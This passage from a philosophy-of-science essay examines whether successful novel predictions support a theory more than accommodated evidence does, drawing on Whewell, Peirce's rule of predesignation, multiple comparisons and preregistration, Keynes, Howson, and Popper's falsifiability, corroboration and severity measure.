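Johannes Kepler's early cosmology is on the same list. In *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596), he argued that God had spaced the planets so that the five regular solids would fit between their spheres, and that a soul in the sun drove the planets round, with a weaker effect on those farther away. None of this is true. In 1609, after he had come to think of the driving power as a physical force, he concluded that the sun must rotate to sweep the planets along, and within a few years observers of sunspots found that it does. Kepler had reached a new fact of a different kind from a false theory. The test was not very severe, though, because a false theory has a fair chance of being right about whether the sun rotates. Kepler estimated that one rotation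 takes about three days, but it takes about 25.

The discovery of Neptune is a less clear case. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position. Both men had assumed that the planet was much farther from the sun than it is, but they succeeded mostly because of Newton's theory of gravitation. The case therefore mainly shows that a successful prediction does not support every assumption behind it.

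The two theories that Whewell admired most are stronger counterexamples to his claim. The wave theory as he knew it included the elastic ether, and Einstein's general relativity has replaced Newton's theory of gravitation, which gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. Both theories achieved consilience but neither is exactly true, so Whewell was wrong to say that consilience had never supported a falsehood. His more modest conclusion, that successful predictions indicate a large portion of truth, is consistent with these examples, since both theories were right about a great deal.

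### Would success be a miracle?

A modern version of the argument from chance appears in the debate over scientific realism, the view that the evidence justifies us in believing that well-developed scientific theories are true or nearly true. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that realism is the only account of science that does not make its success a miracle. Alan Musgrave later confined the argument to successful novel predictions, since it is no miracle when a theory agrees with facts that its author built it to fit. On this version, a long record of such predictions would be a miracle if the theory were not at least approximately true.

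Realists thus claim only approximate truth, which allows them to accept that Newton's theory was not exactly right. Their opponents reply with the pessimistic induction, which Larry Laudan made famous. It holds that most theories that succeeded in their day turned out to be false, so we should expect the same of ours. Many realists answer that the parts of a theory responsible for its novel successes tend to survive when the rest is abandoned. They cite the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, and nineteenth-century optics. Those parts are easy to identify after scientists have replaced a theory, but much harder to identify beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauvain Leconte accepts only that predictive success shows that some part of a theory is true, not which part.

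The base rate is a problem here as well. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, argued in 2004 that the no-miracles argument commits a fallacy if it moves from success to truth without information about how common true theories are. In the table above, a single success leaves a theory 92% probable on one base rate and 9% probable on another, and nobody has a list of all possible theories from which to work out the right base rate.

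Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied in 2017 that we can learn something about the base rate from how often a field's theories succeed. Suppose scientists in a field have tested 1,000 theories and 200 have passed. If a false theory has a 1 in 100 chance of passing, luck accounts for at most about 10 of those successes, so at least 95% of the successful theories should be true. On this reply, the argument needs the record of a whole field, not just the success of one impressive theory.

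The reply is valid as far as it goes, but it requires a full count of failures. Whewell himself remarked that people soon forget the hypotheses they reject and remember only the successful one. Kepler was unusual in recording his failed attempts at length. If scientists in the imagined field had really tried 20,000 theories and forgotten most of them, luck alone would produce about 200 successes. The figure of 1 in 100 also needs defending, because a false theory that shares some of its laws with the true one, as Mill thought the ether theory did, may pass far more often than that.

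## Peirce's rule of stating the hypothesis first, and Keynes's denial

A single investigator can lose count of failed hypotheses as easily as a whole field can. Someone who searches a table of figures for a pattern tries and drops dozens of ideas, often without noticing, and remembers the one that fitted. To prevent this, the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, who had long experience of astronomical measurement, proposed that investigators state a hypothesis before making the observations that test it.

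In an 1878 magazine article, *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, Peirce wrote that one should put a hypothesis as a question before making the observations that are to test it. He added that one should record failures as honestly as successes, and not choose only the kinds of prediction that one already knows the hypothesis gets right. He was thinking partly of the comparative mythologists, who collected resemblances between legendary heroes and the sun and concluded that the heroes were the sun in disguise. He recalled that some ingenious logician had proved in the same way that Napoleon was only a personification of the sun.

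Five years later, in *A Theory of Probable Inference* (1883), Peirce named the rule "predesignation" and gave a reason for it. Anyone who reasons from a sample to the class it came from must decide which property to look for before examining the sample. The facts can be old, so someone who states a hypothesis and then checks it in an old biographical dictionary is predicting in Peirce's sense.

### Why the property has to come first

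Peirce treated reasoning from samples as the reverse of deduction. If two-thirds of the beans in a bag are white, a large random handful will probably be about two-thirds white. So if we decide to count white beans and then draw such a handful, we can infer that the bag contains about the same proportion of them. This works because a large random handful seldom differs much from the bag in a feature we chose beforehand.

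Any sample misrepresents the class it is drawn from in some respect. Peirce pointed out that one can always draw a curve that passes through one set of points and misses another. He concluded that the members of any collection share some property, however contrived, that the remaining objects lack. An investigator who chooses the property after seeing the sample can always find one that the whole sample shares, so finding it is no evidence about the rest of the class.

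Peirce illustrated this with the first five poets in a biographical dictionary and their ages at death: Aagard, 48; Abeille, 76; Abulola, 84; Abunowas, 48; and Accords, 45. He found three regularities in these ages:

- The difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.
- The first digit raised to the power of the second also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.
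- The prime factors, counting 1 as a prime factor, add up to a multiple of 3.

Abulola died at 84. The difference between the digits is 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The fourth power of 8 is 4,096, which also leaves 1. The factors of 84, counting 1, are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7, and they add up to 15, which is divisible by 3. The other four ages also pass all three tests, but there is no reason to expect the next poet's age to do so. Keats, who died at 25, fails all three.

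Such a pattern is easy to find. Suppose some property sorts ages into three equally common groups. Five random ages will all fall into the same group one time in 81, so someone who tries 81 such properties should expect to find one that puts all five ages in the same group.

Peirce found the same mistake in the work of the chemist Lyon Playfair. Playfair had noticed that the specific gravities of diamond, graphite and charcoal were close to the square, cube and fourth roots of 12, the atomic weight of carbon. He thought other elements would probably follow the same law. Silicon did not quite fit, so he took the cube root of half its atomic weight for one form, and boron needed another adjustment. Peirce refused to count these cases because Playfair had changed the formula to suit them. That left eight specific gravities for which Playfair had fixed the law in advance, and the law held for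 four of them.

Peirce then asked whether four out of eight was better than chance. He paired the specific gravities of each element with the atomic weight of a different element, and found that the formula agreed with the right weights no more often than chance would produce. He also noted that using a standard other than water for specific gravity would have destroyed the pattern.

His other example, Bode's law, helps him less than he thought. Peirce wrote that the first true planet discovered after the publication of this simple formula for the planets' distances from the sun had shattered it. Astronomers knew of six planets when the formula appeared, and the seventh, Uranus, fitted it to within about 2 per cent. Only Neptune, which is more than a fifth closer to the sun than the formula allows, refuted it. Bode's law was therefore wrong even though it had passed a test on a planet it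 could not have been fitted to, so following Peirce's rule does not make a single success strong evidence.

Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, stresses that Peirce attached probability to procedures, not hypotheses. He asked how often a way of reasoning leads to the truth, and thought that asking how often a theory is true would make sense only "if universes were as plentiful as blackberries". On this view, the order of events can matter even when the theory and the evidence are the same, because picking the property afterwards is a different procedure from naming it beforehand and misleads far more often.

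The investigator need not name the proportion in advance as well. Marsha, who measured her desk and then concluded that it was about 150 centimetres wide, did not break the rule, because she had already decided to measure the width when she read the tape.

### A hundred comparisons at once

Statisticians now express the danger in terms of significance tests. A result is significant at the 5% level if luck alone would produce one at least as striking no more than 5% of the time. If a researcher tests 100 correlations between things that have no connection, about 5 will be significant at that level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

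| Unrelated comparisons | Expected number that look real | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% |

In the second part of the same paper, Mayo gives the example of researchers who want to show that hormone replacement therapy benefits women. They compare treated and untreated women on 20 factors, find an impressive difference in memory, and then test memory on the same data. They report a 5% risk of a false result, but if the treatment does nothing, the real risk is about 64%.

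The statistician Leslie Kish discussed a real instance in 1959. Freud's followers taught that the way parents feed, wean and toilet-train an infant shapes the child's personality. The sociologist William Sewell tested this on Wisconsin farm children in a study published in 1952. He ran 460 tests and found 18 results significant at the 5% level, where luck alone should produce about 23. Eleven of the 18 agreed with Freudian expectations and seven went the opposite way. Someone could have reported only the eleven as striking support for Freud, but Sewell reported all 460 tests and concluded that he had found no good evidence of an effect.

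Peirce had worked out a version of this problem himself. If an investigator examines one sample for many properties, the margin of error must be wider, but it grows slowly with the number of properties. For 1,000 properties it is only about five times as wide as for one. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a sample 25 times as large makes up for the difference. Even 10 billion properties would require a sample only 100 times as large. Peirce thought that people would seldom notice as many as 1,000 striking properties in a class of things, so failing to name the property in advance hardly matters in a very large sample. He suggested that the real reason to prefer simple hypotheses, by which he meant familiar ones, is that there are few of them, so a search among them has few chances to succeed by luck.

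Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Peirce among those who think that evidence already known when somebody proposes a theory confirms it less strongly. This describes Peirce's considered position, but he was stricter when he discussed Playfair's carbon figures. There he wrote that a pattern found only after looking at the data could only suggest a question and "ought not to create any belief". A few pages later he allowed that such a pattern has "some slight weight", though he thought it usually wiser to ignore it.

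### Samples and explanations

The argument for predesignation is about samples. Newton's theory of gravitation is not a claim about what proportion of a class has some property, and we cannot draw a random sample of its consequences. Peirce nevertheless extended the rule to hypotheses in general in 1883, and endorsed the maxim that one may accept a hypothesis only when successful predictions have verified it. Taken alone, the maxim is close to the exclusive thesis.

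Peirce later said, in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), that while writing on probable inference he had been so preoccupied with induction that he forgot the peculiarities of "abduction", his word for framing a hypothesis to explain observed facts. An abduction has to start from known facts, since it explains them. Peirce thought that explaining them justifies only testing the hypothesis. Induction comes afterwards, when the investigator works out further consequences and checks them. Peirce acknowledged that these consequences cannot be a strictly random sample, because nobody can count them or treat them as equal units. The arithmetic of the 5% level therefore does not apply to theories of this kind.

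Writing about ancient history in 1901, Peirce advised testing a hypothesis by examining those of its consequences that would be "very unlikely or surprising" if it were false, rather than by seeing how well the known facts agree with it. He held that the strength of such a test depends on how far the result goes against what we would have expected without the hypothesis, and that nobody can measure this exactly. Popper later defined the severity of a test in nearly the same terms and tried to measure it.

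Peirce thought that a hypothesis gains more by surviving tests than Popper's corroboration allows. As Mayo points out, he held that a hypothesis that passes a series of unlikely tests acquires a standing among scientific results. Much like Whewell, he valued successful predictions of an entirely different kind above successful predictions of more of the same phenomena.

Peirce's own attempt to follow this advice shows how hard it is. An ancient story says that Aristotle's papers lay in a damp cellar for well over a century before anyone edited them. While working out what we should find if the story were true, Peirce wondered whether Aristotle tended to fill his sheets. If he did, his short books should fill whole numbers of sheets. Peirce counted the lines in nineteen of them, added ten to each count for the heading, and found that eleven came within an eighth of a sheet of a multiple of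 68 lines. He calculated that this would happen by chance less than once in 500 times.

But Peirce got the figure of 68 lines to a sheet from the same counts. If he was free to choose any length from 50 to 90 lines, the chance that at least one would fit as well could be nearly one in ten, even before allowing for his choice of ten lines for the heading. He had stated his question first, as his rule demands, but had still left himself considerable freedom to find the answer he was looking for.

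### Keynes's denial

The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed Peirce's example of the poets in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that "the peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation is altogether imaginary", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes and to which Popper later replied.

Keynes agreed that the generalisation about poets' ages is worthless, but for different reasons. It rests on only five cases and has no connection with anything else we know, and we have good reason to think that poets' ages follow no such law. If we knew nothing else about poets, he argued, it would be as good as any other generalisation that rests on so few cases and so weak an analogy. It does not matter when somebody thought of it. If we had to think of every hypothesis before looking at the cases, we would make fewer generalisations,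 but he saw no reason to think they would be better.

Keynes then explained why prediction looks so impressive. People who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some reason for it from earlier knowledge. If the data agree, both that reason and the new evidence support the hypothesis, whereas a hypothesis framed merely to suit the data has only the data to support it. If the advance proposal was a pure guess, the data support it no more than if it had been proposed afterwards. He applied this to the Nautical Almanac, which lists the positions of the sun, moon and planets in advance. Some people thought its daily success was the best proof of the laws of dynamics. Keynes replied that its value lies in the great variety of cases it lets us check, all of which follow from one principle, and not in its being printed beforehand.

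A base-rate calculation like the one for Whewell's argument shows how much difference it can make to have earlier reasons to expect an effect. Suppose 1 in 10 of the effects that researchers have good grounds to expect are real, but only 1 in 200 of those they come across by trawling through data. Suppose also that real effects always pass a test at the 5% level, and unreal ones pass 5% of the time. After a significant result, an expected effect is about 69% likely to be real, and one found by trawling about 9%.

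Keynes and Peirce disagreed partly because they used probability to measure different things. Keynes meant the degree of belief in a hypothesis that the evidence makes reasonable. Peirce meant how often a method leads to the truth. Suppose one team names memory in advance, another finds it by testing 20 factors, and both get identical figures for memory. Keynes can say that a reader who knows everything relevant about hormones and memory should believe both teams equally, because failing to find an effect on eyesight, for example, is not evidence about memory. Peirce can say that the second team's method would have produced at least one false finding about 64% of the time. Both are right, and which point matters more depends on what the reader knows. Few readers of a research paper know as much as Keynes assumed, and if the second team doesn't mention the other 19 factors, readers cannot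 even tell that it searched.

Keynes's argument therefore counts against strong predictivism but is compatible with the weak version. If hypotheses proposed in advance usually have better grounds, people who cannot inspect those grounds can take an advance proposal as a sign of them. Keynes considered one other reason to distrust people who already have the data, that they may be tempted to "cook" the evidence, but he thought it mattered only when the investigator's impartiality is in doubt.

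### Howson and the adjustable number

Colin Howson, who devised the example of the bizarre curve, made Keynes's argument more exact in the 1980s. He compared a theory that implies a result outright with one that contains a free parameter, an adjustable number that its supporters set using the result.

Suppose that theory T implies that a measurement will give 7. Its rival S says only that the measurement will give some whole number from 0 to 9. Once the result turns out to be 7, supporters of S adopt a definite version, S₇, that sets the number at 7. Let T and S each have a probability of 10% beforehand. S has ten equally likely versions, so S₇ starts at 1%. If neither theory is true, let the chance of a 7 be one in ten. The total probability of a 7 is then

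0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Both T and S₇ imply the result, so Bayes's theorem divides the starting probability of each by 0.19. T rises from 10% to about 53%, and S₇ rises from 1% to about 5%. Both rise by the same factor, and in that sense the result supports S₇, which was fitted to it, as strongly as T, which predicted it. T ends up ten times as probable as S₇ only because it started that way. The calculation doesn't depend on when the hypotheses were stated, so it would come out the same if a supporter of S had guessed 7 before the measurement.

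The theory S as a whole falls from 10% to about 5%, because it allowed nine other results that did not occur. An accommodated fact can therefore be good evidence for one version of a theory but poor evidence for the theory itself. The same problem arose with Aristotle's sheets. Peirce's counts were a reasonable guide to the length of a sheet if Aristotle regularly filled them, but weaker evidence that he did so.

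Howson's argument does not count against every theory with an adjustable number. If S had been ten times as probable as T at the start, S₇ and T would have ended up equally probable. People can also disagree about the starting probabilities, and then the argument explains their preferences but does not settle who is right.

### Preregistration

Researchers now follow Peirce's rule formally when they preregister a study, which means depositing a dated public record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. The leading medical journals began requiring clinical trials to be registered in 2005, and many psychologists took up preregistration in the 2010s after colleagues failed to reproduce well-known experiments. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named the opposite practice, in which researchers present a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come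 first. He called it HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known".

In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials published before 2000 with later ones. Of the earlier trials, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 later trials, whose investigators had to register that outcome in advance. Registration may not explain all of the drop, since other things also changed over those years, including the treatments that comparison groups received. But a drop is what we would expect if earlier investigators had often chosen their main outcome after seeing which one looked best.

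The dispute over whether a hypothesis is weaker because someone formed it late has continued. The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration on grounds close to Peirce's, because it allows readers to judge how easily a study could have produced a false finding. Another psychologist, Mark Rubin, replied in 2025 that preregistration does not help readers judge severity as Popper understood it. Popper's severity depends on what the theory and background knowledge imply, and readers can work this out no matter when the researcher thought of the hypothesis. Rubin added that if researchers may depart from their registered plans, preregistration also does not help readers judge how easily a study could have produced a false finding. Dellsén's point about faked data gives a further reason not to treat every late hypothesis as inferior.

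Rubin's reply to Lakens is strongest for theories with definite consequences. If a theory implies a particular figure for the bending of starlight, anyone can check the derivation, and a registered date adds little. The reply is much weaker for a loose hypothesis such as "the treatment improves wellbeing", which a researcher can test with a dozen questionnaires and several ways of handling missing answers. The published argument may look equally sensible whichever combination gave the significant result, and readers can learn how many analyses were run only from a complete record of them.

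## Popper's argument that easy confirmations do not count

Peirce learned to distrust easily found patterns by working with samples, while Karl Popper came to distrust easy confirmations through the politics and psychology of Vienna just after the First World War. Popper described this experience in a 1953 Cambridge lecture, published in 1957, which contains his rule that only risky predictions count.

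### Marx, Freud, Adler and Einstein

In 1919 the Austrian Empire had just collapsed and Vienna was full of revolutionary slogans. Popper, who turned seventeen that July, belonged to a circle of students who discussed Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology", which traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper had briefly been a Marxist, and he helped Adler in his social work with working-class children.

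Popper's friends admired Marx, Freud and Adler because their theories seemed to explain everything. Popper recalled that a Marxist found confirmation on every page of the newspaper, even in what it left out. Freud's followers said that their clinical observations constantly verified his theory. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler, who had never seen the child, at once explained the case by feelings of inferiority. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler replied, "Because of my thousandfold experience." Popper answered that he supposed this new case had made the experience thousand-and-one-fold.

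Popper's joke was that Adler had used his theory to interpret the case and would now count it as evidence for the theory. He might have collected the other thousand cases in the same way. Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, meaning that he had turned a primitive drive to a noble purpose. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that did not fit both theories.

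Einstein's theory of gravitation was different because it implied that starlight bends near the sun by a definite amount, and the astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse could have found that it did not. Popper added that few of the students believed Einstein's theory was true, so his complaint about the other three theories was not simply that he thought them false.

Popper drew seven conclusions, two of which are about evidence. First, a confirmation counts only if, without the theory, we would have expected an event that would have refuted it. Second, it counts only if we can present it as "a serious but unsuccessful attempt to falsify the theory". A confirmation can meet one condition without the other. Someone may stumble on a surprising consequence of a theory without trying to refute anything, and someone else may try earnestly to refute a theory at a point where everybody already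 expects it to succeed. Popper required both conditions. He also held that investigators must agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory, whereas Peirce asked them to say in advance what they were looking for.

### The argument step by step

Popper did not number his premises, but one can set out his reasoning as follows:

1. Anyone who looks for confirming instances can find them for nearly any theory.
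2. If a theory would have fitted whatever happened, its agreement with what did happen is no evidence for it.
3. Nobody can justify induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, so no number of instances makes a theory probable.
4. What observation can do is refute a theory, so the way to learn from experience is to attempt refutations.
5. Therefore an observation counts in a theory's favour only if the theory has survived a genuine test.

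The argument depends heavily on its second premise, which someone can accept while rejecting the third. Suppose we give a psychological theory a 30% chance of being true. A man sees a child drowning, and if the theory is false, there is a 20% chance that he will jump in. If the chance is also 20% when the theory is true, his jumping in leaves the theory's probability at 30%, however well its supporters can explain it afterwards. Now suppose a more definite theory, also starting at 30%, makes the chance 60%. If he jumps in, the theory's probability rises to about 56%, and if he stays on the bank, it falls to about 18%.

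This is an instance of a general rule of probability:

P(T) = P(T | E) × P(E) + P(T | not-E) × P(not-E).

A theory's present probability is an average of what it would be after result E and after the opposite result. If E would raise it, the opposite result must lower it. Inductivists, who think that evidence can make a theory probable, therefore have their own reason to dismiss a result that could not have been otherwise. Wesley Salmon, who defended induction against Popper, held in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that it isn't enough to deduce a prediction from a theory and find it true. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, imagines someone who proposes a new force of nature that acts only in a parallel universe we can't reach. Nobody could refute the proposal, but for the same reason nobody could find evidence for it.

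Freud's theory may have been less accommodating than Popper thought. Sewell tested what Freud's followers said about infant training, so some of their claims were open to refutation. Popper's complaint applies better to the clinical evidence. He quoted Freud's admission that nobody could refute the suggestion that the analyst's influence produced most of the dreams useful in analysis, and Freud's surprising comment that this did not make the results less reliable. If patients would produce such dreams whether or not the theory is true, the dreams are no evidence for it.

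Marxism was a different case because the original theory did not fit everything. Popper thought that Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and had turned out false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Since they would have made them agree whatever happened, the agreement is not evidence for the theory either, as with the amended hypothesis about nourishing bread.

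The first two premises do not by themselves establish the exclusive thesis, the view that only successful predictions support a theory. They require only that the evidence could have gone against the theory, not that anyone predicted it or that the opposite result would have refuted the theory outright. Norton points out that the word "prediction" appears only seven times in Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Darwin relied mainly on facts that naturalists already had, and argued that a false theory could hardly explain so many large classes of them. Those facts could have gone against him. If geologists had found rabbits in the oldest fossil-bearing rocks, for example, his theory would have been in serious trouble. Popper needs his premises about induction and refutation to dismiss such evidence on the ground that it did not result from an attempted refutation.

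### Popper's rejection of induction

In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that past experience gives us no reason to infer anything about cases we have not experienced. The past success of such inferences cannot justify them, because relying on it requires another inference of the same kind. Popper found this conclusive and restated it as an infinite regress. A principle that justified induction would be a general claim about the world. We would have to justify that claim by induction from experience, which would require a higher principle, and so on without end. He thought the same problem arose for the claim that induction makes theories only probable.

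Hume believed that people and animals reason by induction even though they cannot justify it. Popper went further and said in *The Problem of Induction* (1953, with part of his 1974 reply to critics) that induction does not exist. What looks like induction, he said, is guessing and then eliminating mistakes. In the 1953 lecture he cited a report of puppies that sniffed once at a lighted cigarette and fled, and a few days later ran away sneezing from a rolled piece of white paper. They had formed an expectation without any repetition. This is evidence against Hume's view that expectations come from habit, but an inductivist can say that the puppies generalised wrongly from one case.

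Popper's historical examples also prove less than he wanted. People have long cited the rising and setting of the sun every 24 hours as a law beyond reasonable doubt, but it fails in the far north. The Greek traveller Pytheas of Massalia told of a land with a midnight sun, and for centuries people called him a liar. Newton's theory had more observational success than any other and still gave way to Einstein's. Both cases show that success does not guarantee truth, but they do not show that it leaves a theory's probability unchanged. The observers of the sun had also all looked from similar latitudes, which a careful inductivist would have counted as a weakness in the evidence.

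Popper's case against probability therefore rests on the regress. Norton replies that the regress starts only if all inductive inferences depend on one universal principle, and he thinks they don't. Darwin inferred from the success of pigeon breeders that nature could also change species by selection. According to Norton, particular facts justify that inference, not a general rule about analogies. Animals inherit traits, and both breeders and natural conditions affect which animals survive. Other evidence supports these facts in turn, and Norton holds that in a mature science such supports form a network that doesn't rest on a first principle. A follower of Hume will ask what justifies the network as a whole, and Norton answers that nothing remains to justify once each inference in it has its own support. Philosophers will probably keep disagreeing about whether that is enough.

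The fourth premise depends on a difference between proving a law and refuting it. A thousand white swans do not prove that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it. The refutation is deductive, so Popper could use it without relying on induction. The difficulty is deciding whether the bird is really a black swan. Popper granted that scientists can doubt any observation and that testing has to stop somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his comparison of this process to a trial, in which the jury agrees on a statement of fact that a later court may overturn.

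The philosopher Hans Reichenbach objected that scientists decide whether to accept a refuting observation by judging how probable it is, and so bring induction back. Norton gives an example from 1925, when the American physicist Dayton Miller announced that he had detected the earth's motion through the ether, which would have refuted Einstein's special theory of relativity. Popper praised Einstein for saying that he would give up the theory if others confirmed the result. But Einstein had added that there was practically no probability that Miller was right, and that he would gladly bet against him. Popper can explain why Einstein would have had to abandon the theory after accepting Miller's result, but he has more trouble explaining why Einstein was reasonable to doubt it.

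### Being scientific and being well supported

Popper said that his original problem was to distinguish science from pseudo-science, not to decide when a theory is true or acceptable. But his seven conclusions move between that problem and the question of when evidence supports a theory, and he sums them up by saying that a theory is scientific if it is refutable. We can often tell from what a theory implies whether it is refutable, before anyone does an experiment, but whether the evidence supports it depends on how the experiments turn out. Einstein's theory was as refutable in 1918 as in 1920, but in 1918 it had not yet passed the eclipse test.

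A theory can be scientific by Popper's standard and have nothing in its favour. Norton mentions psychics who claim to help the police solve murders, and whose predictions investigators can check and commonly find false. This is less of a problem for Popper than Norton suggests, since Popper meant refutability to show that a claim is open to test, and he would reject the psychics' theories because they fail the tests.

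A statement can also have excellent evidence without being refutable. No search could refute "There are black swans somewhere", because there would always be somewhere else to look, but a single black swan establishes it. Popper knew that the negation of a refutable statement need not be refutable. He replied to critics who stressed this that he had never offered refutability as a test of whether a statement has meaning. But the example also counts against his view that only refutable claims can have empirical support. The probability rule easily accounts for the example, since each failed search makes the existence of black swans a little less probable.

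### Corroboration

If nobody can justify induction, surviving a test does not make a theory probable, any more than the confirmations a Marxist finds in the newspaper do. Popper held that survival counts because it adds to the theory's corroboration, meaning its record of surviving severe tests. He had earlier called this "confirmation", but gave up the word because other philosophers had come to use it to mean that evidence makes a theory more probable.

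Popper also had an argument against treating corroboration as probability that does not depend on Hume. The more content a statement has, the less probable it is. "It will rain tomorrow between three and four" is less probable than "it will rain tomorrow", but it is more informative and easier to refute. Scientists who wanted only high probability would do best to say very little, but they want theories that explain a great deal. Popper concluded that a high degree of corroboration can't be a high probability.

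This shows that probability is not the only thing scientists want, but they could want both probability and content. A bold theory may be improbable at first and become much more probable by passing a test. In the example used to assess Whewell's argument, one success raised a theory's probability from 1% to 50%. Scientists would often choose the same theory whether they went by corroboration or confirmation. But a physicist who calls a theory confirmed is giving us some reason to believe it, while one who calls it corroborated, in Popper's sense, is describing its record in tests.

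### Why rely on a well-tested theory?

Salmon thought Popper could not explain why anyone should act on that record. His *Rational Prediction* (1981) begins with a physicist on an aeroplane who asked a boy which way his helium balloon would move when the plane accelerated. The boy said it would move back. The physicist said it would move forward, and a stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that he was wrong. The balloon moved forward. Salmon used the story to show that people make predictions for different purposes. Someone testing a theory can learn as much from a false prediction as from a true one, but someone who has placed a bet needs a true one.

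To predict what a balloon will do next year, we need a general statement about balloons, and countless such statements agree with everything observed so far. One is that helium balloons always move forward in accelerating planes. Another, artificial one is that they move forward until the end of this year and backward after that. Popper advised choosing the better corroborated statement, but he also wrote that the degree of corroboration is "merely" a report on past performance and that nobody can use it to predict future performance. He might object that the second statement's claim about next year has never been tested, but the first statement's claim about next year hasn't been tested either. Salmon concluded that corroboration either tells us something about the future, in which case it is inductive, or gives us no reason to choose one statement over another when we predict.

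Popper's colleague John Watkins replied that a person who has to act must choose some hypothesis, and that it is rational to choose the better corroborated one because there is "nothing else to go on". Salmon answered that one could also toss a coin or choose the hypothesis with fewer letters. Watkins must therefore mean that there is nothing else *rational* to go on, which is what he had to show.

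Watkins had also limited his case to choices in which the stakes are equal for the two hypotheses, and practical choices are seldom like that. Suppose the better-tested hypothesis implies that a dam will hold tonight and its rival implies that it will burst. Evacuating the valley is a small burden compared with the deaths a flood would cause, so even a 5% chance that the better-tested hypothesis is wrong might justify evacuating. The authorities can't tell from a ranking of the two hypotheses whether the chance is 5% or one in a million. Popper advised people to allow for the possibility that even the best theory will fail, but without probabilities he could not say how much to spend on precautions.

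In his 1974 reply, Popper said that we should not "rely" on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is reliable. He said we should still prefer the best-tested theory as a basis for action, because it looks best after critical discussion and he knew of nothing more rational than that. We should use the best-tested theories to criticise any proposed course of action, and adopt the proposal if it survives. He recognised that critics could ask why we should use those theories, and answered that we should use critical methods that have themselves survived criticism. He admitted that this leads to an infinite regress but called it harmless.

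Salmon was not satisfied. He argued that if no method of prediction is better founded than any other, we can defend a belief in fortune cookies by saying that nothing is more rational. Popper could reply that fortune cookies have a poor record, but this answers Salmon only if a poor record is a reason to expect poor results, which Popper would not claim. He openly accepted the consequence, writing that choosing the best-tested theory is not rational in the sense of resting on good reasons to expect that it will succeed, and adding, "There can be no good reasons in this sense."

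Inductivists have no generally accepted answer to Hume either. But they do assert what people ordinarily assume when they choose a medicine that doctors have tested on thousands of patients over an untried one, which is that the trials are a reason to expect the medicine to be safe. Popper recommended the same medicine but denied that there was any such reason. In the 1953 lecture he was less strict, and said that it is perfectly reasonable to act on the assumption that well-tested laws will continue to hold, since we have no better assumption. Most readers would see this as a modest form of induction, though Popper did not.

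In 1984 the philosopher Peter Urbach made the same point with a different argument. Popper held that every universal law has a probability of zero. If so, a well-tested law is no more probable than a refuted one. Popper can reply that a probability of zero does not always mean impossibility. A dart has zero chance of hitting any given exact point on a board, but it still hits one. An unrefuted law may therefore be true, while a refuted one is false. This is a reason to prefer an unrefuted law to a refuted one, but not a reason to prefer a tested law to an untested one. It is also a poor guide to practice, since Popper himself noted that most of the formulas engineers and navigators use with confidence are known to be false.

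Salmon suspected that Popper relied on his realism without saying so, because Popper had written that anyone who believes in an external world believes that it contains regularities. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a defence of Popper on a website run by his followers, replies that Popper held realism as a conjecture, to keep as long as it withstands criticism, and did not infer it from observations. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help with the balloon example. The conjecture that the world contains some regularities doesn't identify them, and a rule that balloons reverse direction at the new year would also be a regularity.

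Norton finds the same difficulty in the rule about risky predictions. A prediction is risky if we should have expected something else without the theory, so the rule requires us to know what earlier theories make it reasonable to expect. Salmon argues that Popper cannot supply rational predictions of this kind. Popper could answer that he means only what the earlier theories imply, whether or not we have reason to believe them. But a clash with an earlier theory is impressive only if that theory deserved some trust. When astronomers found that starlight bends as Einstein had calculated, they were surprised because Newton's theory had worked so well for so long.

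## How Popper measured the severity of a test

Popper's rule about risky predictions depends on what we should have expected without the theory, and in the 1950s he worked out a way to measure this. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, defined the severity of a test using the theory under test, h, the result, e, and the background knowledge, b, which is everything investigators accept as unproblematic while they test h. He wrote p(e, b) for the probability of the result given the background knowledge alone, and p(e, hb) for its probability given the theory as well. The severity is then

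S = (p(e, hb) − p(e, b)) / (p(e, hb) + p(e, b)).

The numerator is how much assuming the theory raises the probability of the result. Dividing by the denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1, and this matters most when a prediction fails. Suppose a precise measurement had a probability of 0.01 beforehand, and the theory rules it out. The difference is only −0.01, but the full formula gives −1, the score for a refutation.

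If the theory implies the result, p(e, hb) is 1, and the severity depends only on how probable the result was without the theory:

| Probability of the result without the theory | Severity | Factor by which the result multiplies the theory's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 100 |
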